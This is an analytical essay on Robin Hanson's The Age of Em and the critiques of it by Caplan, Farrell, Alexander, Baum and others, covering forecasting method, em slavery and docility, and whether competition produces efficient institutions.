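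In *Choices*, the chapter on how to judge the em era, Hanson cites a survey that asked people to evaluate possible futures for 2050. Their answers depended mostly on how honest, warm and friendly future people would be, and very little on wealth, disease, crime or technological progress. Hanson suggests that we think abstractly partly to make a good impression on others, and that by asking whether future people follow our norms, we show that we respect those norms.

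Hanson includes details like cooling pipes and rest breaks partly to pull the reader into near mode. Sandberg thinks this works. In his view, a reader who would normally picture a neat utopia or dystopia has to think about a place with practical details like plumbing, and responding to it begins to seem urgent. The closest comparison he knows is Eric Drexler's detailed designs for nanotechnology.

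But vivid detail can also make a forecast seem more likely than it is, which is what Hanson dislikes about novels. A reader who has pictured the pipes may think more carefully about the em city and also become more convinced that somebody will build it. Hanson told Fitch that he worries about this. He answers that he calls each detail a weak guess and seldom builds on it. That limits how much a wrong detail can damage the argument, but readers may still be too convinced by the picture as a whole. Baum would have liked more of a story. He found that the book bogs down when read straight through, partly because it explains the creation of the em world in chapters 12 and 28 instead of at the start. He cites research on risk messages to suggest that a more story-like structure might even reduce some biases. So the case against plots is a good warning about exceptions and borrowed credibility,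 but it doesn't show that readers of an encyclopedia end up with more accurate beliefs.

### One scenario or several

Professional futurists often use *scenario planning*, in which they plan for several possible futures instead of relying on one. *Grasping the Future*, an essay comparing scenarios with other techniques, explains the usual steps. Planners identify the forces that drive change and separate what they can treat as fixed from what is uncertain. They then write several plots in which the uncertain factors turn out differently, and check a decision against all of them. If it works in every plot, they can go ahead with confidence. If it works in only one or two, they can hedge, or go ahead and watch for early signs that events are following a different plot.

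Hanson writes that building a single scenario in his straightforward way "seems taboo among many professional futurists today". He says the accepted practice is to write a modest number of story-like scenarios that cover the main uncertainties, and he cites a 1995 article on scenario planning by Paul Schoemaker. He also says these scenarios describe an equilibrium instead of a transition, which his own book does too.

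Baum doubts the taboo exists. In his experience, futurists are open to a wide range of approaches and have no reason to reject this one. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) gives him some support, since it found eight categories of scenario technique with 23 variations. A field with that many methods doesn't seem very strict about method, but the count doesn't show how its members receive someone who presents only one future.

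Sandberg offers a plainer explanation for the reluctance, which is that anyone who makes a single forecast will almost certainly be wrong. Adding details makes a forecast more convincing but less likely to be true. People who judge the more detailed version more likely commit what psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*, and critics accuse scenario planners of inviting this mistake too. The planners reply that each scenario makes sense only as part of the set.

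Hanson can't give that reply, so he relies on the idea of a baseline that others can work outwards from. In a passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes, he adds that a picture of what happens "if we do nothing" helps people analyse what they might change.

A planner with four short scenarios can check whether a decision works in all four, but may never work out how pay, speed and city size affect one another within any of them. Hanson works that out at length for one future and gives the alternatives a single chapter near the end, where he briefly considers laws against copying, smaller cities and stronger global government, among other changes. Sandberg suggests looking for the smallest change in the assumptions that would radically alter the outcome, for example by making em lives precious or making change slow. The book needs more of this, because the baseline alone doesn't show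 which results would hold if growth were slower. The wages would, but the 15-kilometre city might not.

### The odds and the test

Hanson puts the chance that this exact scenario will happen at "much less than one in a thousand". He expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent without that condition.

The first number is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose a forecast contains 66 independent details and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.9 multiplied by itself 66 times, which is just under one in a thousand. Yet about 59 of the 66 should still be right, and a reader who had prepared for that future would have prepared fairly well. (Hanson's details are not independent, and he would not give all of them 90 per cent.)

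The other two numbers give a rough idea of how likely he thought his assumptions were. If the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, then

0.30 × (chance that the assumptions hold) = 0.10

and the chance would be one in three. If parts of it would be useful anyway, as the wage argument would be for any worker that employers can copy, the implied chance is lower. Both figures are minimums, so this is only a rough guide. How well such odds suit a book with so much detail is a further question.

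The 2018 paperback kept the scenario. Hanson's blog post *Age of Em Paperback* lists five new sections, called Anthropomorphize, Motivation, Slavery, Foom and After Ems, and reprints a new preface, in which he still aims to show how many reasonable conclusions one can draw about this one future. In the post, he claims at least a 5 per cent chance that something like emulation is the first human-level machine intelligence and that his analysis is "mostly right" about what follows. His earlier figure was 10 per cent, but that was the chance of usefully informing some situations, which seems a looser test, so the lower number doesn't prove that he had lost confidence. He adds that if twenty books about the future are worth having, one of them can be about a 5 per cent scenario.

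Hanson doesn't want critics to judge him mainly on those odds, however. In *My Questions For Bryan* he asks them to accept his premises, rate how well each of his hundreds of forecasts agrees with what simple, widely accepted academic theory would imply, and average the ratings. He then asks them to imagine giving the same forecasting job to a large random sample of tenured social scientists, and to judge where he would rank among them for accuracy and for number of forecasts.

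The averaging is there because anyone can find a few mistakes among hundreds of claims, and people who hear only about the mistakes can't tell how reliable the rest are. Hanson's reason for appealing to consensus is more personal. He told Fitch that someone who builds a large, unusual work alone risks losing touch with reality. He therefore tried to make only one big contrarian assumption, which is common in science fiction, and to treat everything else conventionally. He told Klein he hoped experts in each field would publicly call the book a mostly reasonable application of their basic results.

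Caplan took the test on Econlib and put Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy, mainly because he thinks the whole analysis depends on which people get copied, and there is no standard theory about that. Nobody has given the task to a sample of professors, so his figure is a guess, as any other estimate would be.

The standard is useful because it separates doubts about emulation from doubts about the reasoning that follows. But a high score would show only that Hanson had applied existing theory faithfully. If that theory holds only in societies like the ones it came from, he could score perfectly and still be wrong about the ems. The standard is also little help in judging choices he made for simplicity, such as assuming light regulation, because no theory implies them.

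Hanson's forecast that the economy will double every month does badly even by this standard. That growth is far faster than his own textbook model produces, and the evidence for it is not part of consensus economics.

### Ethnography without fieldwork

*The Age of Em* resembles an ethnography in that it describes a people's work, families, religion and swearing without following any individual. An ethnographer lives among a people, watches them, asks them about what they do and writes about how they live. Hanson told Fitch that his book was a travelogue by "a traveler to the future", who could not expect to make readers love a foreign place but might help them understand it. In *Predictions Volume 1*, Hogan, Laser and Ongweso (2026) use a label for such imagined work, "speculative ethnography", in their subtitle.

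Hanson has no informants, which matters most where ems differ most from us. He told Fitch that he had struggled with how ems would feel about their own copies, because the relationship isn't much like any that people have now. We usually accept our past and future selves as the same person, but copies who exist at the same moment might feel like rivals. Hanson expects clans to prevent this, perhaps by keeping members from seeing each other, so that an em would know its clan only as a voice in its ear giving advice. An ethnographer could ask two copies what they thought of each other and watch them meet. Hanson has to choose the closest present-day relationship instead, and much of what he says about clans depends on that choice.

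Fieldwork also limits what an author can read into a society, because an ethnographer who favours prediction markets can't report them without finding people who use them. Baum complains that Hanson's pages on combinatorial auctions and on prediction markets, a long-standing interest of Hanson's, contain little about ems and seem meant to promote these schemes today. He suspects that Hanson has built his hopes for a more efficient society into the em world. Hanson can reply that strong competition favours efficient institutions. That may be true, but the reply relies on his own judgement of which institutions are efficient.

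### Whose values

Hanson asks readers to see the em era as its residents would before they condemn it. He thinks habits and attitudes change more because people adapt to new conditions than because of moral progress. Modern readers would shudder at what their farming ancestors thought about slavery, sex and war, and they should expect their descendants to seem just as strange. Speaking to Fitch, he compared the em era with the industrial revolution. A farmer who thought of his children as farmers by nature would have seen only loss in it, while one willing to send them to the city could hope they would do well there. In the book's last chapter, Hanson allows that parents may disown children whose values are too opposed to their own, but he asks them to try hard first to see things as the children do.

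Hanson also thinks the em world does well by several common standards. Its people are warm and moral enough to satisfy the kind of people who answered the 2050 survey. Utilitarians, who count how many creatures find their lives worth living, should like it too, because there are so many ems and productive people tend to be happier.

Alexander accepts a good deal of this. He agrees that our ancestors would be horrified by us, and that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world full of people who enjoy working all day. But he is infuriated by people who approve in advance of whatever values the future turns out to have. He says they are picturing values slightly more progressive than their own. He remembers a science fiction story about a fairly ordinary spacefaring society in which rape was legal, and readers were furious with the author for even imagining it. Someone who welcomes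 every future value except the ones that are offensive to mention isn't being open-minded. Alexander also points out that *Brave New World* has plenty of food, little crime and full employment. His own values may be provincial and arbitrary, but they are his, and he sees no reason to stop defending them.

Hanson and Alexander disagree less than this suggests. Hanson grants that readers who reject the em future may be staying true to their core values. He asks readers to make an effort to understand ems, and Alexander has already done so. They differ over how much the ems' contentment should count.

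The wage argument is a problem for Hanson here. Employers copy the people who agree to their terms, like the lawyer who agreed to be copied for low pay, so ems would tend to approve of the em world even if most people living now would hate it. Their contentment is a good reason to think their lives go well for them, but a much weaker reason to create a world that selects such people. Hanson also has to infer that contentment, since there are no ems to ask.

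Hanson told Klein he was "not advocating for this world", and he explains in the paperback preface that he won't say whether he loves or hates it, because critics could then accuse him of bending the analysis to fit his feelings. Yet Baum quotes a proposal in the book to "subsidize the development of related technologies to speed the arrival" of the em era, along with subsidies to make the change smoother, more equal and more transparent.

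Baum calls the book's position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous". He thinks ems would find ways to trick or threaten biological humans out of their wealth, leaving them extinct or barely surviving. He also complains that Hanson never considers in any detail whether creating ems would be good. Hanson does discuss how to evaluate the em world, but he admits that he offers only the beginnings of a policy analysis.

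Baum has the better argument about whether to hasten the em era. Someone could fund a smoother transition while hoping that it never comes. Funding a faster one makes sense only for someone who has decided that the em era is better than what it would replace, or that waiting is worse, and a description of how ems live can't settle that. Hanson's narrower proposal, to speed up research on models of brain cells, is easier to defend because finishing those models early would make a surprise arrival less likely and give people more time to prepare.

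## Caplan's objection that everything depends on who is copied

Hanson's ems descend from about a thousand people out of billions, yet he predicts how they live mostly from research on ordinary people. Bryan Caplan thinks this ruins most of the book. In his first review on Econlib, he says Hanson repeatedly infers that because humans usually do X in situation Y, and ems are copies of humans, ems will usually do X too. But he thinks employers who could copy anyone would copy the most "robot-like" people available, meaning humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve without complaint. Studies of typical couples or voters would be a poor guide to them. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan adds that such ems would differ only modestly from any other AI, and that discussing their love lives and religion is silly.

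Hanson does forecast who gets copied. On the book's website, he describes typical ems as smart, extraverted, conscientious, agreeable, religious and usually married, because he thinks these traits go with productivity. Caplan agrees that competition favours the most productive workers, but he and Hanson disagree about what those workers are like and whether anyone would own them.

### Ems as property

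Caplan (2016) argues that most people won't see ems as human, so the law won't treat them as human either. Biological humans will at first decide which brains to copy and what situation the copies wake up in, so slavery will be an option if no moral or legal barrier stops them. Caplan says that, apart from such barriers, an owner's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that he can't tell how much they could do. Copying solves that problem, because the owner can run a few dozen copies of a worker with their lives at stake, see what they achieve, and then demand as much from every other copy under threat of horrible pain. Caplan doesn't expect human control to loosen later, since treating ems kindly costs more as their number grows, and workers bred for docility are unlikely to organise a revolt.

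Caplan concludes that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves with little human personality. Hanson had understood him to mean all ems. Caplan doesn't find this prospect gloomy, because he doubts that ems would be conscious. He pictures a world of rich, safe humans whose ems feel no pain.

The argument relies on both docility and pain, which are hard to combine. Workers who are content to serve don't need threats, so ems who have to be threatened aren't very robot-like. Owners might select for docility and use pain to overcome any remaining resistance, but the better they selected, the less the pain would matter. Threats also work only if ems respond to fear much as people do, whether or not they feel anything.

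### The missing humans

Hanson says he leaves aside whether ems are conscious and asks only how they would live. Caplan thinks Hanson is only pretending to be agnostic, and that the whole book rests on the assumption that ems are as human as we are. As evidence, he estimates that about 2 per cent of the book is about biological humans, and thinks a truly agnostic author would have given them half. The table of contents supports his low estimate, since only one of about 150 sections is titled "Humans".

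Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, answers that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so giving humans and ems equal treatment would have made a very short book. Caplan finds this bizarre. On Hanson's own account, these people become rich and stop working almost overnight. In his second round on Econlib, Caplan asks how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would become of their politics, religion and competition for status. A social scientist could say something about all of these, so the book does leave a gap.

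Hanson's focus on ems doesn't prove that he tacitly assumes they are conscious. His inferences depend on ems acting like people, which they do by definition, and an author can write mostly about the larger and stranger group without deciding who is conscious. Better evidence for Caplan is that Hanson calls ems the reader's "descendants", a word that Caplan, like most people, would use for biological children and grandchildren.

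### Whether threats and ownership would pay

Hanson argues in the book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, so it probably doesn't motivate their workers well. Caplan replies that they don't use it because their workers would quit. Where quitting is impossible, he expects terror to work even for complex tasks, citing Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and quickly produced a bomb. But American scientists, most of whom could resign, had built a bomb four years earlier without a design to copy, so it isn't clear how much the fear added.

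Caplan's point about information is stronger. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine-tenths of his workers. Past owners couldn't judge accurately what each slave could do, which Caplan thinks is why they often mixed threats with rewards. An owner of ems could find out from other copies of the same worker.

Peter McCluskey, in a comment on the five-step post, objects that this works only if tasks stay uniform over long stretches of em time. If a human checks on a kilo-em once a day, about three subjective years pass for the em between checks. McCluskey compares such a worker to a sailor on one of the longest voyages of past centuries. An owner could appoint a fast em as overseer, but McCluskey expects em managers to sympathise with em workers, as human managers do with human workers. The owner would therefore have to find an overseer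 who didn't.

Caplan had told Hanson to read the literature on slavery, and *The Future of Slavery* reports what Hanson found. The rights to control a person's pain, actions and income are separate, and owners have combined them in different ways. On plantations and in mines, owners typically held all three and used pain to force work. Domestic slaves and those in complex jobs usually had more discretion and could keep some earnings, because their owners needed them to be attentive and willing. In some southern cities, slaves chose their own work and paid their owners a fixed sum, a share of their income or both, an arrangement close to debt. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so he thinks full control would be inefficient and ordinary debt would work as well as slavery.

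Hanson understates how common slavery was in the American South. He puts slaves at about 10 per cent of the population, but the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) points out in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that the share ran from at least 25 per cent in Tennessee to 57 per cent in South Carolina. An Econlib article on the economics of slavery reports that, after long debate, economic historians firmly established that slavery was profitable for the average American owner. So competition alone doesn't remove slavery where the work suits it. Hanson accepts this for plantations, but he and Caplan still disagree about complex work.

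Hanson also argues that low wages remove most of the profit from owning an em. If an owned em is as productive as a free one, the owner gains only the difference between the free em's wage and the cost of running the hardware. If the wage is 1 per cent above that cost, the owner gains almost nothing, and paying for a little monitoring would use up the gain. But Hanson allows wages of up to about four times the hardware cost. At that wage an owner could keep three-quarters of what a free em would have earned, so the argument works only if wages fall close to subsistence.

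In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson answers the premise about early human control by saying that the first scans destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be murdered. He imagines well-paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. That makes a slave economy unlikely at the start, but it is a weaker safeguard later, because nothing binds whoever ends up with the copies to honour what the volunteers expected. Hanson admits that if the law allowed it, copies of one enslaved em could fill a whole sector.

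### Sympathy and docility

In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson tried to restate Caplan's position well enough for Caplan to recognise it. He thought it rested on a belief that sympathy between strangers has a huge influence on how people treat one another. Caplan (2016) graded the attempt and confirmed the main point. He thinks a slave today would earn an owner much more than a free worker earns an employer, because a worker who can quit can bargain for a share, and that sympathy is what prevents slavery. He expects people to treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, more like characters in a videogame. His evidence is *The Twilight Zone*, in which attitudes change at once when someone who looks human turns out to be a machine. Hanson cites *Westworld* and *Battlestar Galactica* for the opposite view, but television fiction is weak evidence for either position.

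Even if people did own ems, the ems could still have personalities. Caplan thinks they wouldn't, because docile slaves are cheaper when nobody has to spend resources on frightening them. Hanson replies that docility could outweigh every other quality only if rebellion were frequent and expensive, and then slaves would be a bad investment. If owners avoided rebellion by choosing extremely docile workers, they would lose the initiative and creativity that complex jobs need. He also reports that personality researchers find docility goes with neuroticism, agreeableness and low openness to new experience, and that only agreeableness helps in most jobs.

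The dilemma assumes that more docile workers must be less able. An employer choosing from billions of people might find someone both brilliant and obedient, and even a small advantage in obedience could decide between two equally able candidates. But such a person may be harder to find than it sounds. *Alexander on Age of Em* is Hanson's reply to Scott Alexander, who expects employers to drug ems until they think only about the task. Hanson points out that breaks raise productivity in ways that don't seem to depend on motivation, that a wandering mind can notice hidden problems, and that people who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to those who manage their colleagues well.

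People also remain recognisable when they work much harder. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average, and historians still understand them by comparison with people today. Caplan has a good case that selection would be strong and that ems would be more obedient than most of us, but a weak case that they would have almost no personality.

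### The five pages

Hanson didn't think em personality mattered to most of the book, and on Twitter he challenged Caplan to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan limited the draw to three of the book's six parts, those on economics, organisation and sociology. A random number generator gave him pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336, and he quoted 23 passages and commented on each. Beforehand he thought at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong if ems were robot-like slaves. Afterwards he lowered this to 80 per cent, though he said he didn't quite know how to score the exercise.

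The table sorts his comments by the reason he gives.

| Page and topic | Accepted | Too vague to judge | Rejected because ems would be docile or owned | Rejected even on the book's premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 189, growth | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 216, cities | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 241, teams and clans | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 304, identity | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 336, biological humans | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 10 | 5 |

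Caplan accepts, for example, that productive firms could spread quickly by copying whole teams, and that few biological humans could earn wages except by serving one another. He writes "Very vague, but ok" three times, and can't tell what Hanson means in a passage about copied teams sharing parks. On page 304 Hanson suggests that ems, who never fall physically ill, might use temporary mental illness as an excuse to get out of obligations, and Caplan answers that robot-like ems wouldn't make excuses.

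Caplan also raises objections that accept the book's premises. He asks why computer viruses wouldn't trouble ems as germs trouble us, why virtual beings would want to live near one another, and why innovation would still come in many small steps if the innovators were so alike. He also asks why humans wouldn't tax ems, although the passage he quotes is about taxing retired humans.

Excluding the four vague passages, Caplan rejected 15 of 19 (79 per cent), which matches his own estimate. Ten of the 15 rejections rest on docility or ownership, including all of those on the pages about teams and identity but fewer than half of those on the pages about growth and cities. So he is right that the premise matters a great deal, at least to the book's account of social life.

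In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reaches lower figures. He sets aside four passages, two of them because he thinks Caplan misread them, and counts every "ok" as agreement. That leaves 12 rejections out of 19, or 63 per cent, and he says the figure would be 31 per cent without the robot-like premise. This method favours Hanson, because being too vague to dispute doesn't make a forecast accurate, and Caplan never said he would accept the other passages if ems had ordinary personalities. Caplan accepts that humans could live safely as retirees only because he expects docile ems, and he thinks human-like ems would soon turn on the humans.

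None of these percentages is the score Hanson asked for, because his standard takes the book's premises as given. In ten comments Caplan replaced a premise with his own, so he didn't consider what accepted theory implies. Only the five objections in the last column directly address what it implies, and he cites no research for them. The sample is also tiny. Page 336 comes from the one section about biological humans, so a subject that fills about 2 per cent of the book makes up a fifth of the test. Hanson counted about 35 claims on the five pages and couldn't tell how Caplan had picked his 23 passages.

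### The percentile, and what survives docile ems

Hanson asked Caplan how he would rank among tenured social scientists given the same task. Caplan answered on Econlib that Hanson would be in the 20th percentile for accuracy but the 99th, or even the 99.9th, for the number of forecasts. He ranked Hanson's accuracy low because no standard theory predicts who gets copied. But the other social scientists would have no such theory either, and if most of them also reasoned from ordinary people, the shared mistake wouldn't lower Hanson's rank. Caplan's ranking requires many of them to notice that the forecasts depend on who is copied, and he gives no reason to think they would.

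Hanson added a reply to *My Questions For Bryan*, listing six conclusions he thinks don't depend on how robot-like ems are, at least within the usual human range. They concern wages and growth, career length, city congestion, signal delays, spurs and training.

The conclusions about delays and training hold whatever the temperament of the people copied. A docile kilo-em still has to be within 15 kilometres of its colleagues to meet them without a lag. If training one worker costs 100,000 and a firm runs a thousand copies, the training costs 100 per copy.

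Low pay and faster growth survive too. Hanson's 2001 model assumes nothing about what machine workers want, and the price of an owned em's labour falls towards the cost of its hardware just as a free em's wage does. Ownership changes who receives any surplus. It may also change what factories make, since Caplan expects rich humans to want more variety. (His objection to monthly doubling is a separate matter.)

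If Caplan is right, spurs are easier to create but save less money. A docile em should object less to being ended, and an owned one would have no choice. But most of the saving comes from skipping sleep and leisure, and a workaholic takes less leisure. Spurs halve the cost of a working hour for an em that works 12 hours of each subjective day, but cut it by only a third for one that works 16.

The conclusion about careers holds only in part. Running faster shortens any em's career in calendar time, whatever its personality. But the number of subjective years before a mind becomes too inflexible depends on psychology, and docile people might reach that point sooner if they are less open to new experience. Their owners might then erase them instead of paying for a slow retirement. Virtual meetings avoid traffic whatever the ems are like, but this only removes a limit on city size. Workers with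 no social life would have fewer reasons to gather, which makes an already weak argument for giant cities weaker.

Most of the list therefore stands up to Caplan's objection, because it consists of results about copying, speed and distance. The same may not be true of most of the book, which also has whole chapters on mating and politics and sections on ritual and identity. Hanson's qualification about the usual human range also matters, because Caplan's ems are meant to be far outside it. Hanson evidently thought the subject needed more work, since three of the five sections he added in 2018, as listed in *Age of Em Paperback*, are "Anthropomorphize", "Motivation" and "Slavery".

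### Evidence that could settle it

In 2017 Hanson offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that people in an extended survey would see machine characters who act human, like those in *Westworld*, as creatures to avoid hurting. Caplan (2017) declined because he thinks such answers predict behaviour badly, and he compares them to endorsements of vegetarianism by people who eat meat. He offered to bet instead that no country with more than 10 million people will give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States won't extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery, to AIs. Laws are better evidence than surveys of whether anyone could own an em, but they would not show what sort of person employers choose to copy.

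Job advertisements give some evidence on that. Brenčič and McGee (2023), in *Employers' Demand for Personality Traits*, found that firms mainly ask for people who are extroverted, conscientious and open to experience. Conscientiousness fits both Caplan's and Hanson's predictions, but the other two traits fit Hanson's much better. However, these firms are hiring people who can quit and who often have to deal with customers. A better test would compare the most productive people in complex jobs to see whether the obedient ones achieve less than others of equal ability. It would have to measure their work separately from their promotions, because an ambitious person may rise today through self-promotion that an owned em would never need.

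*Employers' demand for personality traits and provision of incentives* (Brenčič and McGee, 2023), a later version of the study, reports that firms looking for conscientious workers are less likely to offer incentive pay and promotion. Employers may therefore be able to replace some rewards by choosing people who work hard anyway, which helps Caplan's argument about selection. It also suggests that employers would have less need to use pain.

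Evidence on threats is harder to get, because researchers can't take away people's freedom to quit and see how well they design software. Historians could compare coerced scientists with free ones of similar ability working on similar problems. Ems would allow a much cleaner comparison, because a firm could make a hundred copies of one engineer, leave half free to quit or bargain, and threaten the other half. The firm would need to run the trial for several subjective years, since fear might raise output for a month before sabotage and lost initiative began to show.

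## The objection that social science cannot predict particular societies

Caplan thinks Hanson describes the wrong society because he is wrong about which people employers would copy. Someone who got that right might still predict the rest correctly. The political scientist Henry Farrell enjoyed the book, but in *The Age of Em Won't Happen* (2016) he doubts that anyone could predict the society even then.

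### Forces and outcomes

Farrell says his doubts loosely resemble Karl Popper's case against *historicism*, the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. Popper argued that history depends heavily on what people learn, and that nobody can know in advance what people will discover. Farrell leans more on Ernest Gellner, a philosopher and anthropologist who sometimes sided with Popper and sometimes opposed him. Gellner thought we could work out what produces a society's range of options, "even if specific prediction continues to elude us".

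The Arab revolts of 2011 are a good example. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, an essay on expert forecasting, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) recall that US intelligence analysts knew about the forces that could cause unrest in Tunisia and Egypt and often said so. But those forces had existed for years, even decades, and nobody could have known that one fruit seller's suicidal protest would set off the revolts. By Gellner's standard, the analysts did about as well as social science allows.

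Popper's argument affects Hanson less than one might expect, because Hanson assumes the most important discovery rather than trying to predict it, and asks what would follow. Popper didn't object to conditional predictions as such. However, billions of ems would go on inventing things, and Hanson can't know what they would invent.

In *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers by comparing weather with climate. Someone with good data on wind and air pressure can predict the weather a few days ahead, but after some weeks can give only the general odds. If a lasting change such as carbon emissions shifts those odds, one may be able to predict the shift far into the future. Hanson thinks Farrell accepts forecasts of social weather but rejects forecasts of social climate. He sees his book as a single best guess with wide uncertainty, and suspects that Farrell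 takes him to be claiming more. He also asks why anyone would study a range of possible futures without learning which are likelier. Farrell himself makes a claim about the odds when he suspects that the future will contain more hierarchy than Hanson expects.

That last point is fair, and it leaves the dispute over how far anyone can narrow the range. But the climate comparison makes Hanson's forecasts seem better supported than they are. Climate scientists have well-tested physics and long records, while Hanson has only two earlier changes of era to learn from, the arrival of farming and of industry. The comparison also suits some of his forecasts better than others. Low em wages would result from millions of separate hiring decisions that all push the same way, much as a climate results from countless days of weather, but a legal system can depend on one war or a few powerful people.

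### Whether competition finds the best institutions

Farrell mainly objects to the assumption that social evolution quickly settles on the most efficient arrangements. He thinks this assumption is implausible, though common among economists interested in evolution. Firms in real markets do become somewhat alike, but he thinks politics and people's preference for others like themselves explain this at least as much as the discovery of what works best. Evolution may lead a society to new arrangements, but "haltingly, and in unexpected ways".

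Hanson states the assumption openly. On one of the five pages that Caplan drew at random, Hanson says the em economy would replace inefficient arrangements "more aggressively and more easily" than ours does. Caplan replied on Econlib that this seemed reasonable, and for firms it does. Today a company that wants to imitate a rival has to guess which of the rival's habits make it successful and then persuade its own staff to adopt them. An em firm could copy its best branch, including everyone in it, without knowing why that branch does well. But it would copy the branch's bad habits too, so even this process wouldn't find the best version of each practice.

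A practice that everyone shares is much harder to replace. In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander gives the example of John Watkins, an engineer who predicted in 1900 that English would have dropped the letters C, X and Q by 2000. Alexander thinks Watkins reasoned as Hanson does, expecting the letters to disappear because they are inefficient. They survive because a writer who gave them up alone would just be misspelling words. Laws, currencies and technical standards are hard to replace for the same reason. Hanson also expects a handful of cities to hold nearly all ems, which would leave city governments with few rivals to learn from or lose to.

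Jason Smith, commenting under Farrell's post, defends convergence with a mathematical argument that needs no selection at all. Suppose a society has *n* independent traits and limited resources to spend on them. If one picks a society at random from all the possible ones, the chance that it uses at least 99 per cent of its resources is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

By this formula, a society with two traits has about a 2 per cent chance of being close to the limit of what is possible, and one with a thousand traits has a chance of more than 99.99 per cent. So nearly every complicated society would be close to the limit. But using up resources isn't the same as using them well, and societies don't arise at random. Even if the argument worked, it would support Farrell's view, because a vast number of very different societies lie near that limit and the formula gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

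Hanson asks whether Farrell believes that societies are as likely to move away from efficient practices as towards them, and whether everything economic historians have learned from thinking about efficiency is an illusion. Farrell doesn't need to believe either, because a tendency towards efficiency can be real and still be too weak to show which institutions a society will have at a given time. The wage argument depends only on an employer preferring the cheaper of two equally good workers, but a forecast of institutions often depends on many people changing together, against the wishes of those who benefit from current arrangements.

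### Prediction markets and auctions

This problem is worst where Hanson forecasts the institutions he likes. One is the prediction market, which a firm could use to estimate the chance that a product will be ready by June. If a contract that pays a dollar if the product is ready in time trades at 70 cents, the traders put that chance at about 70 per cent. Another is the *combinatorial auction*, in which people can bid on packages. An airline that wants a take-off slot in one city only if it also gets a landing slot in another can bid for the pair without the risk of winning just one.

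Alexander shares Baum's suspicion that Hanson is promoting these schemes, and calls the book, among other things, a manifesto. He thinks the assumption that competition produces the best institutions is dangerous for a forecaster, but very useful to an author who wants to explain his ideas about the best institutions to thousands of people who think they are reading "fun science-fiction".

One reason to doubt that em firms would use prediction markets is that most of the case for them applies just as well to firms today, and most firms manage without them. Gardner and Tetlock report that companies and governments spend huge sums on forecasts and hardly ever check their accuracy. During the Second World War, the young statistician Kenneth Arrow warned his army superiors that their month-long weather forecasts were worthless. They answered that the commanding general knew this but needed the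 forecasts for planning. Hanson, in his invited response to Gardner and Tetlock's essay, began by remarking on how little interest we seem to have in better forecasts. So he knows that competition has failed to remove this inefficiency. He can reply that em firms would face tougher competition and couldn't get away with bad decisions. But em managers with human habits might still dislike having their forecasts checked.

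Prediction markets have grown enormously since the book came out. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) reports that Polymarket and Kalshi were trading billions of dollars a month by 2026. Sports betting made up about 90 per cent of Kalshi's volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up more than 80 per cent of Polymarket's. The institution Hanson backed did spread, but mostly as a form of gambling. That looks a lot like Farrell's idea of evolution, in which a society finds something new but not what the theorist had in mind.

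Ems might not need these markets much. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions a company founder who said his AI forecaster had turned 35 dollars into 2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A firm with such a forecaster could ask it directly, and an em firm could do the same by hiring a copy of the best human forecaster. Markets also work by combining what different people know, and copies of one person know mostly the same things. Perhaps a thousand clans would differ enough to make the markets worthwhile, but someone would have to argue for that from the nature of ems.

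### A world run by hierarchies

Farrell takes his alternative to Hanson's future from the novelist Hannu Rajaniemi, who imagines a civilisation across the solar system full of copied minds called *gogols*. The techniques that create gogols can also reshape and break them, which leads to a vast system of hierarchies built on exploitation. Farrell thinks Hanson gives priority to markets and little or no place to hierarchy, while roughly the opposite is true in Rajaniemi's books.

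Hanson distrusts fiction because plots distort the societies they are set in. But Rajaniemi's plots are more or less heist capers, with little connection to the world around them. Farrell has mixed feelings about this as a reader, but as a social scientist he finds it useful because Rajaniemi hasn't had to bend the society to suit the story. He adds that if social science can't make specific predictions, there is very little difference between Hanson's project and good science fiction. Both work out the consequences of certain trends fairly systematically and give readers a better sense of what could happen.

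Farrell also can't find a consistent answer in the book to whether ems are free. Sometimes Hanson seems to say that ems could detect enslavement and refuse to cooperate, which would push society towards free markets. At other times he seems to say that whether they are free makes little difference. Hanson replies that much of the book doesn't depend on the answer, but some parts do, such as the discussion of how ems might discover that someone has secretly enslaved them.

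Farrell briefly mentions a model by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that deserves more attention. In their "jungle", people don't trade, and the stronger take what they want from the weaker. Suppose three ems each need one of three computers. The strongest takes the one she likes best, the next strongest takes his favourite of the other two, and the weakest gets what remains. Nobody can then do better without someone else doing worse, which is what economists usually mean by an efficient outcome. So even if competition led ems to an efficient society, we still wouldn't know whether they had reached it by trade or by force.

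Neel Krishnaswami, another commenter under Farrell's post, makes a more fundamental objection. Most economic theory takes people's wants as given, so he argues that it becomes irrelevant if owners can program what their workers want. He suspects that Hanson chose ems because they are the only future beyond humanity in which economics still applies. Niall McAuley replies in the same thread, using the reasoning behind Hanson's premise, that people who have to emulate a brain probably can't edit it much. Krishnaswami also overstates the loss. The wage argument would still hold, as it does if ems are docile or owned, although Hanson's forecasts of em marriage, politics and religion would be worthless.

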